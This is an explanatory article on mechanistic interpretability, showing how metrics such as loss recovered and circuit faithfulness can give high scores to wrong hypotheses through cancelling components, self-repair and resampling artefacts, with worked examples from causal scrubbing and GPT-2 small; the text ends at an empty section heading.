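# How a wrong mechanistic hypothesis can still recover most of a model's loss

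## What loss recovered measures and why a high score seems to show that a hypothesis is right

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the aim as being able to evaluate, predict and control a network's behaviour. Each such explanation is a *mechanistic hypothesis*, a claim about which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes.

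Researchers can read and overwrite every number inside a network, so they can test a mechanistic hypothesis by experiment. They replace the internal values that should be irrelevant or interchangeable if the hypothesis is right, run the network, and measure how much of its performance remains. They usually report the result as a percentage, called *loss recovered*, and commonly treat a high percentage as evidence that the hypothesis is right. Wrong hypotheses can also score high. To see how, we need to look at the test, the scale behind the percentage, and the assumptions that lead from a high score to a true explanation.

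### Components, activations and ablations

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and processes it in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs are the usual *components* of an explanation. Researchers number heads by layer and then by place within the layer, both starting from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer. An *activation* is the list of numbers a component outputs for one input.

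*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the network's output. This is attractive because a component only takes values that it would really produce on some input, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over the dataset, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on a random other input.

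*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a random other input. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that the network would run equally well without it. Resampling tests this claim because it keeps the usual range and variation of values and breaks only their link to the present input. The paper's appendix gives a toy example of how setting activations to zero can mislead. A network normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but has learned to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero triggers the fallback, so performance holds up and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 instead gives the network a misleading value, and performance drops.

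*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier write-up of the Redwood work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, points out that ablations are suited to finding which components matter for a behaviour, but not what information each one processes. Causal scrubbing is an attempt to test both at once.

### How causal scrubbing works

A hypothesis for causal scrubbing has three parts, which Redwood writes as (*G*, *I*, *c*).

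- *G* is the model's computational graph: a diagram whose nodes are the network's computations and whose arrows show which results feed into which. Researchers may redraw it in a more convenient form provided that the new version gives the same output on every input in the dataset, a property known as *extensional equality*.
- *I* is the interpretation graph, a smaller diagram whose nodes are things a person can understand, such as "is the first number greater than 3?".
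- *c* is the correspondence, which pairs each node of *I* with a node of *G* and respects the arrows. It contains no rule for translating a value in *I* into an activation. Any node of *G* without a partner is unimportant under the hypothesis.

These three parts determine which swaps are permitted. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example. If the hypothesis is that a node detects whether the input is even, then the node's activation on one even input should work equally well on any other even input. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps throughout the network at once.

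Redwood's own small example is a network that takes three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, and D combines them. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second number is above 3, and D computes whether at least one of these holds. C and the third number play no part. One run of the algorithm goes like this:

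1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7) with the label True. The loss at the end of the run will be the loss against this label.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. "First or second number above 3" is true of the reference input, so D's activation may come from any input of which it is true. Suppose the algorithm draws (8, 0, 4).
3. Go back one level. On (8, 0, 4) the first condition is true and the second is false. So the algorithm draws a fresh input for A with a first number above 3, for instance (9, 2, 1), and another for B with a second number of 3 or less, for instance (1, 3, 6). For C it draws any input at all.
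4. Go back again. Only the first number matters to A, so A keeps the 9 and receives second and third numbers from a random input. B likewise keeps the 3 and receives random first and third numbers.
5. Run the network forwards from these patchwork inputs and compare the output with True.

If the hypothesis is right, the output is still True, even though almost nothing of (5, 6, 7) is left in the network. If D actually required both conditions, this run would have produced False and a high loss. To give A and B different inputs, the algorithm treats the network as a tree in which each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. It repeats this for many reference inputs, and the average loss over all the runs is the *scrubbed loss*.

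Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation graph only to decide which inputs count as equivalent at each node. It doesn't check whether A's activation looks like a yes-or-no answer, or intervene on the interpretation to see whether the network changes in the same way. Redwood's post acknowledges that the algorithm tests a weaker claim than the hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a mathematical treatment of the subject, also notes this, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of the three formal tests it compares.

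### From a loss to a percentage

Loss is a number for how bad a model's predictions are. For a classifier it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. A scrubbed loss of 1.3 means little on its own, so Redwood places it on a scale:

loss recovered = (shuffled-label loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled-label loss − model loss)

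The model loss is the intact network's loss. To compute the shuffled-label loss, researchers keep the network's outputs unchanged and pair each one with the label of another input chosen at random.

If the shuffled-label loss is 4.0 and the model's loss is 1.0, the difference between them is 3.0. A scrubbed loss of 1.3 then gives (4.0 − 1.3) / 3.0, or 90%. A scrubbed loss of 0.7 gives (4.0 − 0.7) / 3.0, or 110%, which means the swaps have improved the network, for example by disabling a component that was lowering its measured performance. A scrubbed loss of 4.6 gives −20%. *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and is mainly useful for comparing losses.

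Trivial hypotheses can score 100% or 0%. If *I* has a single node and the hypothesis is that the whole network computes the correct label, the algorithm only swaps outputs between inputs that share a label, so the average loss doesn't change and the score is 100%. If the hypothesis is that the network's outputs don't depend on its inputs, every swap is allowed and the score is 0%.

The formula for loss recovered uses only the average loss. Redwood considered comparing the full distribution of outputs before and after scrubbing, but decided against it because some of a network's behaviour is noise, and a hypothesis would have to explain that noise too.

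Work on circuits uses a scale of the same form. A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components and connections hypothesised to produce the behaviour, and researchers test it by ablating everything else. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which presents an algorithm for finding circuits, treats them as a small class of causal scrubbing hypotheses that specify only whether each path through the network matters, not what the nodes represent. This restriction greatly reduces the computation needed, because the number of paths in a full causal scrubbing test can grow exponentially.

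The circuit's score is its *faithfulness*. In the version that Mueller and colleagues use,

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty circuit))

where *m* is a measure of performance and the empty circuit is the network with every component ablated. Their *m* compares the network's raw scores for two answers: the one that is correct for the original input, and the one that would be correct for the altered input that supplies the replacement activations. If *m* is 0 for the empty circuit, 3.0 for the model and 2.7 for the circuit, faithfulness is 90%. The one formula turns into the other by replacing performance with loss, which reverses every sign, and the empty circuit with shuffled labels.

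Some researchers define faithfulness as the plain difference in *m* between the circuit and the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's whole probability distribution over the next token is from the model's. Two papers that both report "faithfulness" may therefore have measured different things.

### The parenthesis classifier

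Redwood's main demonstration is a small transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that labels strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it passes two tests. It must contain equally many opening and closing parentheses, and the nesting depth must never go negative, meaning that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Redwood Research put forward three claims about how the network does this:

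1. Three heads pass the important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compute whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 computes whether the nesting depth stays non-negative throughout.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get what they need from the first parenthesis position alone. Head 0.0 has by then written the overall proportion of opening parentheses there, and the token itself shows whether the string starts open.
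3. Head 2.1 reads every position, and at each one the relevant information is whether the nesting depth, counted from right to left, is negative.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of the loss, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. Adding claims lowered the score because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. With all three claims, a single run could combine material from 51 different strings. The losses for claims 1 and 2 (0.53) and claims 1 and 3 (0.68) add up to roughly the loss for all three (1.22). Redwood concluded that its account was reasonably accurate but "subtly incorrect in several ways".

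The result was a modest success in some respects, but the scrubbed network's loss of 1.22 is worse than that of a constant guess. In the dataset, 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of 0.573. The Redwood team later pointed this out and said that the comparison should have been in the original write-up.

| What produces the predictions | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy | Score if the constant guess were zero |
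|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% | 48% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% | 8% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% | 0% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% | −19% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% | −113% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% | −651% |

(The last column and the percentages for the constant guess follow by arithmetic from the losses and the 26%.)

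The score is high because its zero point is the loss with shuffled labels. The intact network is almost certain of every answer, and shuffling the labels makes about 39% of those answers wrong. Each wrong answer then has a loss of about 11, which brings the average to 4.30. A constant guess based only on the share of balanced strings has a loss of 0.573, so it already recovers 87% of the loss. If that guess is used as the zero point instead, the score for claims 1 and 2 falls from 88% to 8%. The standard error on the loss for those claims is 0.04, so even 8% is hard to distinguish from zero.

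Redwood made this choice because it wanted to explain why the network makes the particular guesses it makes, and someone with no explanation would have to treat those guesses, overconfidence included, as unrelated to the inputs. The scrubbed network also keeps the intact network's confidence, so each error adds a lot to its loss. It labels 82% of strings correctly, against 74% for the constant guess, and the team expected that rescaling its outputs alone would bring its loss well below that of a constant guess. This seems a fair defence of the claim that the hypothesis captures something, but it does not justify reading 72% as "72% of the mechanism".

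Two further results from the same experiments show that a difference of a few points on this scale may be little help in judging a hypothesis. In a first version of claim 1, heads 1.0 and 2.0 computed only whether the counts were equal, with no check on the first parenthesis, and this version scored 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, so the first version had the wrong feature, but the team remarked that they could not have detected the mistake from the 88% alone. To test claim 2, the team replaced head 0.0's output on the relevant paths with its output on a random string. This removed the information that the head supplies according to claim 2, and the score fell from 88% to 84%.

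### What "correct" may mean

The first version of claim 1 was wrong in one sense and right in another, and "correct" has at least three meanings in this literature.

A hypothesis can be right about the *outputs*, the *location* or the *algorithm*. It is right about the outputs if the network gives the same answers with the same confidence after the swaps. It is right about the location if the parts it names are the ones that carry the information to the output, which in the parenthesis network are heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1. It is right about the algorithm if those parts compute what it says they do, for example if head 2.1 computes a condition on nesting depth and not some other property that correlates with it in random strings. The first version of claim 1 named the same heads as the final version but had the wrong computation for two of them.

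Finding where a network computes a behaviour is a different task from working out which algorithm it uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses this distinction to divide the field's practice into two phases. Researchers first find the smallest part of the network responsible for a behaviour, then give each piece a meaning that people can understand. A circuit's faithfulness score is, at most, evidence about the first phase.

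The scores directly measure outputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats faithfulness as a comparison between the circuit's input–output function and the full model's. It notes that agreement on a single input is very little evidence about the algorithm, since two quite different functions can give the same output for one input. The score also doesn't always track outputs well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes cases in which a candidate circuit got a higher faithfulness score than the known mechanism while reproducing substantially less of the model's behaviour. Chan and colleagues state outright that even a correct prediction of the full input–output behaviour does not make the claims about the network's internals correct.

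### The argument from a high score to a right hypothesis

People naturally take a high score as a sign that a hypothesis is right. In a comment some months after publication, one of the Redwood authors wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He added that a score of something like 95% would have made him intuitively sympathetic to the view that the explanation was basically correct. This intuition depends on five premises.

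1. If a hypothesis is right, the swaps it permits leave the network's performance intact.
2. If a hypothesis leaves out something that matters, the swaps lower the score.
3. If the average loss after the swaps equals the intact model's average loss, the outputs are equal too.
4. If the outputs stay equal under all the permitted swaps, the network's internal process is the one in the hypothesis.
5. No incompatible hypothesis does as well on the same test.

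From these it follows that a hypothesis with a score at or very near 100% is right, in all three senses of the word.

The first premise, that a correct hypothesis will score high, is close to true by construction, because a permitted swap that damages performance is a counterexample to the hypothesis. Researchers can therefore soundly reject a hypothesis when such swaps damage performance. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) applies causal scrubbing to networks for medical statistics and treats a large rise in loss as showing that a hypothesis is incomplete or incorrect. But the premise doesn't imply that a hypothesis with a high score is correct, which is what the conclusion requires. For example, the single-node hypothesis, that the whole network computes the correct label, scores 100% without explaining the mechanism at all.

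The remaining premises have to close that gap, and each has some support. The second draws on the fact that training pushes a network towards low loss, so one would expect most of the information inside the network to be there because it helps, and removing it to raise the loss. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, gives one reason to doubt this. An ablation may have no effect even when the structure is present, because several components share the representation.

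Loss recovered is calculated only from average losses, so using it to judge a hypothesis assumes that averages are enough. That assumption would be safe if a swap could only raise the loss, but a swap can also lower the loss on a single input, so increases and decreases can cancel in the average.

A high score seems to show that a hypothesis is right about the model's internal process because causal scrubbing makes so many swaps. The algorithm combines fragments of 51 random strings, thousands of times over, and a hypothesis that holds up throughout seems unlikely to have done so by luck. But the swaps depend only on which inputs count as equivalent. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses two interpretations that have the same input–output behaviour but different internal steps, and causal scrubbing rates both as perfect.

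Researchers seldom test many rival hypotheses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. This is a useful check that the circuits are better than chance, but it is a weak comparison because nobody would have proposed a random set of connections as an explanation.

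## Omitted components that offset one another

A hypothesis can leave out components that matter without lowering its score if those components push the output in opposite directions. Ablating them together removes both effects, which had been cancelling each other out. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the hypothesis is right.

### A worked example

Suppose a network chooses between two answers that are correct equally often. It produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each answer, and the *margin* is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Three components contribute to the margin by simple addition: the first contributes +3, the second +2 and the third −2. The intact network therefore has a margin of 3. If ablating a component sets its contribution to zero, hypotheses about which components matter get these scores:

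| Components in the hypothesis | Margin with the rest ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 100% |
| First and second | 5 | 167% |
| First and third | 1 | 33% |
| First, second and third | 3 | 100% |

The hypothesis that includes only the first component gets the same score as the complete one, although it omits two of the three active components. It is also hard to improve by trial and error. Adding the second component alone makes the margin too high by 2, and adding the third alone makes it too low by 2. A researcher who tests one addition at a time would see a worse match both times and might well stop at the first component.

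Causal scrubbing can detect the omission or miss it, depending on how it draws the replacement activations. By default, Redwood Research's algorithm uses the same random dataset example for all of a node's unimportant inputs. The second and third components then still offset each other, and every run has a margin of 3. If the algorithm used separate examples, their correct answers would differ half of the time, and the two contributions would then add up instead of cancelling. Half of the runs would still have a margin of 3, but a quarter would have a margin of 7 and a quarter a margin of −1. The average loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.35, and loss recovered would fall to about 80%. Redwood regards both methods as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses.

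### Why a trained network contains harmful components

Training may not remove a component that lowers the margin. Redwood Research explains that if a network relies on a heuristic that is only sometimes right, it may also have a component that inhibits the heuristic. On inputs where the heuristic is right, the inhibitor can only hurt performance.

An invented example shows how this can lower the average loss. A heuristic picks the right one of two answers on 90% of training inputs and always gives its answer a lead of 4. The loss is 0.02 when it is right and 4.02 when it is wrong, which averages 0.42. An inhibitor that cuts the lead to 2.2 lowers the average to 0.33, so training favours it, even though it raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.11 on the 90% of inputs where the heuristic is right.

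Researchers usually study a behaviour on inputs chosen to display it, and the heuristic tends to be right on those inputs. If they leave out the inhibitor, they overestimate the heuristic's contribution. That overestimate can then hide the omission of a helpful component. In the worked example, the inhibitor is the −2 and the helpful component is the +2.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

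The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it completes sentences that repeat one of two names, such as "Mary and John were at the shop, and John handed a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task *indirect object identification*. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's margin for the indirect object over the repeated name averaged 3.56, and it ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of them.

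Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, and others steer attention away from that name. Three *name mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The team looked for heads that act directly on the output by replacing each head's direct contribution with its contribution on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. Replacing a name mover's contribution lowered the margin, but replacing that of head 10.7 or head 11.10 raised it considerably. These two heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. The team called them *negative name mover heads* and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

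To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues set all the other heads to their average activations on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's margin differed from the full model's by 0.46, or 13%, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance. They also tested a naive circuit that left out the negative name movers and a group of backup heads. Its margin differed from the model's by only 0.1, or about 3%, so a circuit that omits more components can score as more faithful. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative name movers, because the naive circuit also omits the backup heads.

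The team therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to still agree after the same heads are removed from both. When they removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the naive circuit fell well below it. They then used a greedy search that chose heads one at a time to make the disagreement as large as possible. With all its heads in place, the 26-head circuit reproduces 87% of the model's margin, but when the sets found by the search were removed, it differed from the model by up to 3.09, which is also 87% of the original margin. The naive circuit did about equally badly. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

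### What the negative heads do on ordinary text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of sentences about two names, and found that its main role is to stop the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

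The head's copy suppression lowers the model's overall loss on web text. The 5% of predictions that the head affected most account for half of its benefit, and 80% of a sample of these fitted the copy-suppression pattern. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the output distribution remained.

The same behaviour is harmful in the indirect-object task. Head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict it and it is already in the sentence. Predicting a repeated word is often a mistake in web text, but in this dataset it is always right. Whether a component counts as harmful therefore depends on the data researchers measure it on. McDougall and colleagues also point out that a method that looks only for components that help with a task may miss these heads.

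It is less clear why such heads form. One theory is that they reduce overconfidence, and removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident on balance to underconfident. Another is that they correct crude copying that the network learns early in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides some evidence for this second theory. In models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, copying of the repeated name developed before the heads that suppress it. This order doesn't rule out the first theory. These heads suppress the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, so here suppression helps with the task.

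Opposing contributions may be the normal state of affairs in language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a study of 18 models by Oskin, in which the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the contributions in its favour. (A token can win with a negative total, because only its lead over the other tokens counts.)

### When the opposing components win

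*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studies a task on which the harmful components sometimes outweigh the helpful ones. Seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, had to finish a line of code with the right number of closing parentheses, from one to four. All seven were always right when the line needed one or two, but the four GPT-2 models were never right when it needed four.

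The team translated each component's output directly into logits to see which answer it favoured by itself. In CodeLlama-7b, a code-writing model, head 30.0 favoured the right answer almost 100% of the time across all four versions of the task, while the whole model averaged 96%. Most other components were accurate only in a narrow range of cases and promoted wrong tokens in the rest. The team concluded that the models have sound mechanisms for the task but make errors when faulty ones outweigh them. Their main evidence is that multiplying the activations of the most reliable components by between 1.1 and 2 raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%.

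A hypothesis that named only head 30.0 could therefore look excellent while omitting about 890 other heads and neurons that reached 70% accuracy on at least one version of the task. It could not explain the model's errors, which come from the omitted components. However, reading a head's logits does not measure faithfulness, because the rest of the network is still running and supplying the head's input.

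### Self-repair

In the worked example, the omitted components do the same thing whether or not the others are present. In real networks, later components often compensate when researchers ablate an earlier one, which is known as *self-repair*. A hypothesis can therefore omit an important component and still score well, because ablating that component barely lowers performance.

Suppose we change the example slightly so that the −2 component suppresses whatever the +3 component writes, as a copy-suppression head would. Ablating the +3 component now also removes the −2 contribution, so the margin falls from 3 to 2 instead of to 0. If the +2 component also rises to +3 in response, the margin returns to 3, and a hypothesis that omits the network's largest contributor scores 100%.

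Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated all three known name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead. The team called the eight strongest of these *backup name mover heads*. On this test, the claim that the three name movers are unimportant would have scored 95%.

McDougall and colleagues later measured how much each head after the name movers contributed to the margin, before and after the ablation. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had less to suppress once the name movers stopped predicting the name, and this accounted for 39% of the total compensation. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers stop.

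Wang and colleagues suspected that the self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts and compared two measures of each layer's importance: how much the layer's own output raised the logit of the top answer, and how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the layer's own contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation also disrupts everything downstream.

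In one example from *The Hydra Effect*, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. The paper calls the increase in the later attention layer's contribution the *Hydra effect*, although the compensation was only partial. The experiment used resampling ablation, which replaced the layer's activations with activations from 15 other prompts. This method avoids the fallback in Redwood's toy example, but evidently it does not prevent self-repair in general.

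Self-repair can reverse a ranking of components. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much GPT-2 small's margin on the indirect-object task fell when a group of heads was patched with activations from another prompt. Patching the backup heads reduced the margin by 0.74 and patching the name movers by only 0.14, so the backups looked about five times as important. The team then held some later components at their original values so that they could not compensate, and averaged over many choices of which ones to hold. With this method, patching the name movers reduced the margin by 1.16 and patching the backups by 0.60.

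This correction does not always help. When the team built it into a circuit-finding algorithm, holding all the eligible later components fixed lowered the scores of the resulting circuits on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

Backup heads are also hard to find in an intact network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the three name movers by the effect of ablating each one alone. This ranking scored 0.60 at separating the eight known backups from the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much each one's importance grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.94.

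Researchers disagree about how much of this is repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the opposition is already present in the intact model and that ablation only releases it. In the indirect-object task, all seven heads that fitted its proposed law were counterweights of this kind. The paper also cites Rushing and Nanda, who attributed part of self-repair to LayerNorm, which rescales a network's activations.

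If self-repair happens mostly because components stop opposing the one that was ablated, then it is largely the same phenomenon as the cancelling +2 and −2. But that account seems incomplete, because McDougall and colleagues found backup heads that had no large negative effect in the intact network and began to help only after the ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both processes in the model Pythia-410M. When heads that retrieve information from earlier text were removed one at a time, copy suppression fell almost to zero over the first ten removals, while the response of the backup heads grew.

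### Matching outputs instead of loss

One remedy, proposed in a reader's comment on Redwood Research's appendix, is to compare the scrubbed network's output with the original network's on each input, and to prefer hypotheses that keep both the outputs and the loss close. In the reader's example, a network has learned to compute sin(x), but every label in the test data is 0. If the swaps turned the output into cos(x), the hypothesis would still recover 100% of the loss, because sine and cosine are equally far from zero on average. Comparing the outputs would reveal the difference.

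Redwood's reply was that this would let through fewer wrong hypotheses but would not deal with components that cancel. Suppose the network computes

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

with a separate component for each term. A hypothesis with a single sin(x) matches the output exactly on every input, so no measure of the distance between outputs can count against it, and yet it omits two of the three components. The reply added that the distance from the original outputs is rarely what researchers care about, and repeated Redwood's objection about noise.

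The reply is right about exact cancellation, but that is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, although redundancy is more likely on a narrow slice of the training data. The same is probably true of cancellation. Head 10.7 lowers the right answer's score in the indirect-object sentences, but on web text its effect varies with what the model is about to repeat. Leaving it out would change many outputs on web text, even if another omission hid the change in the average loss. Comparing outputs on broad data should therefore catch some omissions that a narrow dataset would miss.

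When the cancellation is exact, the completeness test of Wang and colleagues also misses the omitted components, because it removes only components that the hypothesis names. Removing the one named sin(x) from both the hypothesis and the network makes both output zero. Ablating the omitted components separately does reveal them, because the network outputs 2 sin(x) without the negative term and zero without the second positive term. But separate ablations can miss backup heads, whose importance may show only after the primary heads are removed.

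## Recovery above 100 per cent

A score above 100% means that the network performs better after the swaps than before them. If the shuffled-label loss is 10 and the intact model's loss is 4, a scrubbed loss of 2 recovers (10 − 2) / (10 − 4), or 133%. Higher scores are better only up to 100%, because the hypothesis is meant to explain why the intact network has a loss of 4. The swaps it permits should leave that loss unchanged, but here they lower it by 2. A scrubbed loss of 6, which scores 67%, would be equally far off in the other direction. Redwood Research notes that the closer a score is to 100%, the more consistent the hypothesis's predictions are with the model.

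Omitting a harmful component can produce a gain like this, which can then hide the omission of a helpful one, as in the previous section. The type of ablation can also produce a gain. Redwood Research describes a model that predicts a quantity and happens to give larger answers when one of its modules is set to its average activation. Even if the module is irrelevant to the task, mean ablation will improve the model's loss on any data for which its answers are generally too low. Resampling avoids this problem, but it can improve a network in two other ways that don't require a harmful component.

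### Drawing shared noise separately

The first starts from a toy network in which a single neuron represents two independent variables. The network's output has a term for each variable and an interference term that mixes them and acts as noise. Redwood Research tests the hypothesis that the network tracks the two variables and that the interference carries no useful information. Causal scrubbing replaces the interference with interference from a random other input. The errors now fall on different inputs but are about as large on average, so the loss hardly changes and the hypothesis, which is true, passes the test.

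Now suppose that a researcher writes the interference as the sum of two pieces. The rules allow this, because the output stays the same on every input. But if the algorithm draws the two pieces from different inputs, the noise shrinks. For two noise terms with variance *s*² each and correlation *r*,

variance of the sum = 2*s*²(1 + *r*)

Suppose a researcher splits a noise term into two equal halves, each with variance *s*². The halves are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1), so their sum has variance 4*s*². Drawing them separately makes the correlation zero and reduces the variance to 2*s*². If the loss is the squared error and the noise has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the other errors, the noise adds exactly its variance to the loss, so the loss from noise also halves. Splitting the noise into *n* equal pieces and drawing each separately divides that loss by *n*, so a researcher could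 make it as small as they liked without learning anything about the network.

Suppose the model's whole loss of 4 is noise of this kind. Splitting it in two reduces the loss to 2, which gives the 133% above. Now suppose the hypothesis also omits a component that supplies part of the correct answer, with a variance of 1. Resampling replaces the component's value with an unrelated one, and the difference between two unrelated values has a variance of 2. The loss goes back up to 4, and the hypothesis scores exactly 100%. If the algorithm had kept the noise in one piece, the loss would have been 6 and the score 67%. The omitted component supplies a third of the variance in the correct answers, since a shuffled-label loss of 10 implies a total variance of 3 (4 from the noise, plus twice 3).

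Researchers can split noise like this by accident, because by default the algorithm draws separate examples for the unimportant inputs to different nodes. If the same noise reaches the output through two nodes, the algorithm treats it as two independent sources of noise.

In the previous section, separate draws exposed the omitted +2 and −2 components because their contributions have a correlation of −1. Their sum has a variance of 0 when they are drawn together and 8 when they are drawn separately. With shared noise, the correlation is positive, and separate draws make the hypothesis look better. Neither way of drawing replacements is safe in general, so it seems sensible to try both and check whether the score changes.

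Separate draws also make the hypothesis more specific. Greater specificity lowered scores in the parenthesis classifier but raises the score here, so adding detail doesn't always make the test harder to pass.

### Information that enters through the swaps

Causal scrubbing can also give a network information that it never had. Redwood Research shows this with an invented game. Each input consists of a number and a setting, EASY or HARD, and the two settings are equally common. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to predict without computing it. The network can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know", and it earns points as follows:

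| Setting | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A network that can't compute hashes should guess on EASY inputs, where a guess earns 0.5 points on average. On HARD inputs a guess would earn −5 on average, so the network should answer "I don't know" and earn 0. Overall, it averages 0.25 points.

The false hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess on EASY inputs and the correct answer on HARD inputs. The hypothesis has a single node, the output. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces each input with a random input that would produce the same output according to the hypothesis, and scores the result against the original input. If the network guesses 0 and 1 equally often, there are four equally common cases:

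| Original input | Replacement | Network's output | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | EASY, with the same guess | The guess | 0.5 |
| EASY | HARD, with a correct answer equal to the guess | "I don't know" | 0 |
| HARD | EASY, with a guess equal to the correct answer | The correct answer | 10 |
| HARD | HARD, with the same correct answer | "I don't know" | 0 |

The scrubbed network averages (0.5 + 0 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 2.625 points, more than ten times the original network's score.

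Nearly all of this comes from the third case. If the correct answer to a HARD input is 1, the algorithm may replace that input with an EASY one on which the network guessed 1. Choosing that replacement requires the hash of the HARD number, which the network cannot compute, so the correct answer gets into the output through the choice of replacement. The scrubbed network does worse than the original on EASY inputs, averaging 0.25 instead of 0.5, but the HARD inputs count for far more.

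A much smaller error in the hypothesis would also raise the score substantially. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network gives the correct answer on only one HARD input in twenty, and "I don't know" on the others. The scrubbed network would still average about 0.48 points, almost double the original network's average. That gain could easily mask the effect of an omission elsewhere in the hypothesis.

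Loss recovered can't capture any of this because it is undefined here. Shuffling the correct answers doesn't change the network's score, because its guesses are still right half the time and "I don't know" still scores zero. The shuffled score and the model's score are both 0.25, so the formula divides by zero. If we shuffled the settings along with the answers, the score that counts as 0% recovered would be −1.125, and loss recovered for the scrubbed network would be 273%.

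A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing without being true, because ignoring correlations sometimes helps a model, as it does in the noise example and the hash game. Redwood Research explains that if ignoring correlations could only harm a model, causal scrubbing could have worked like the proof-checking software mathematicians use, and any hypothesis that passed would have to be true.

### How different scores treat overshoot

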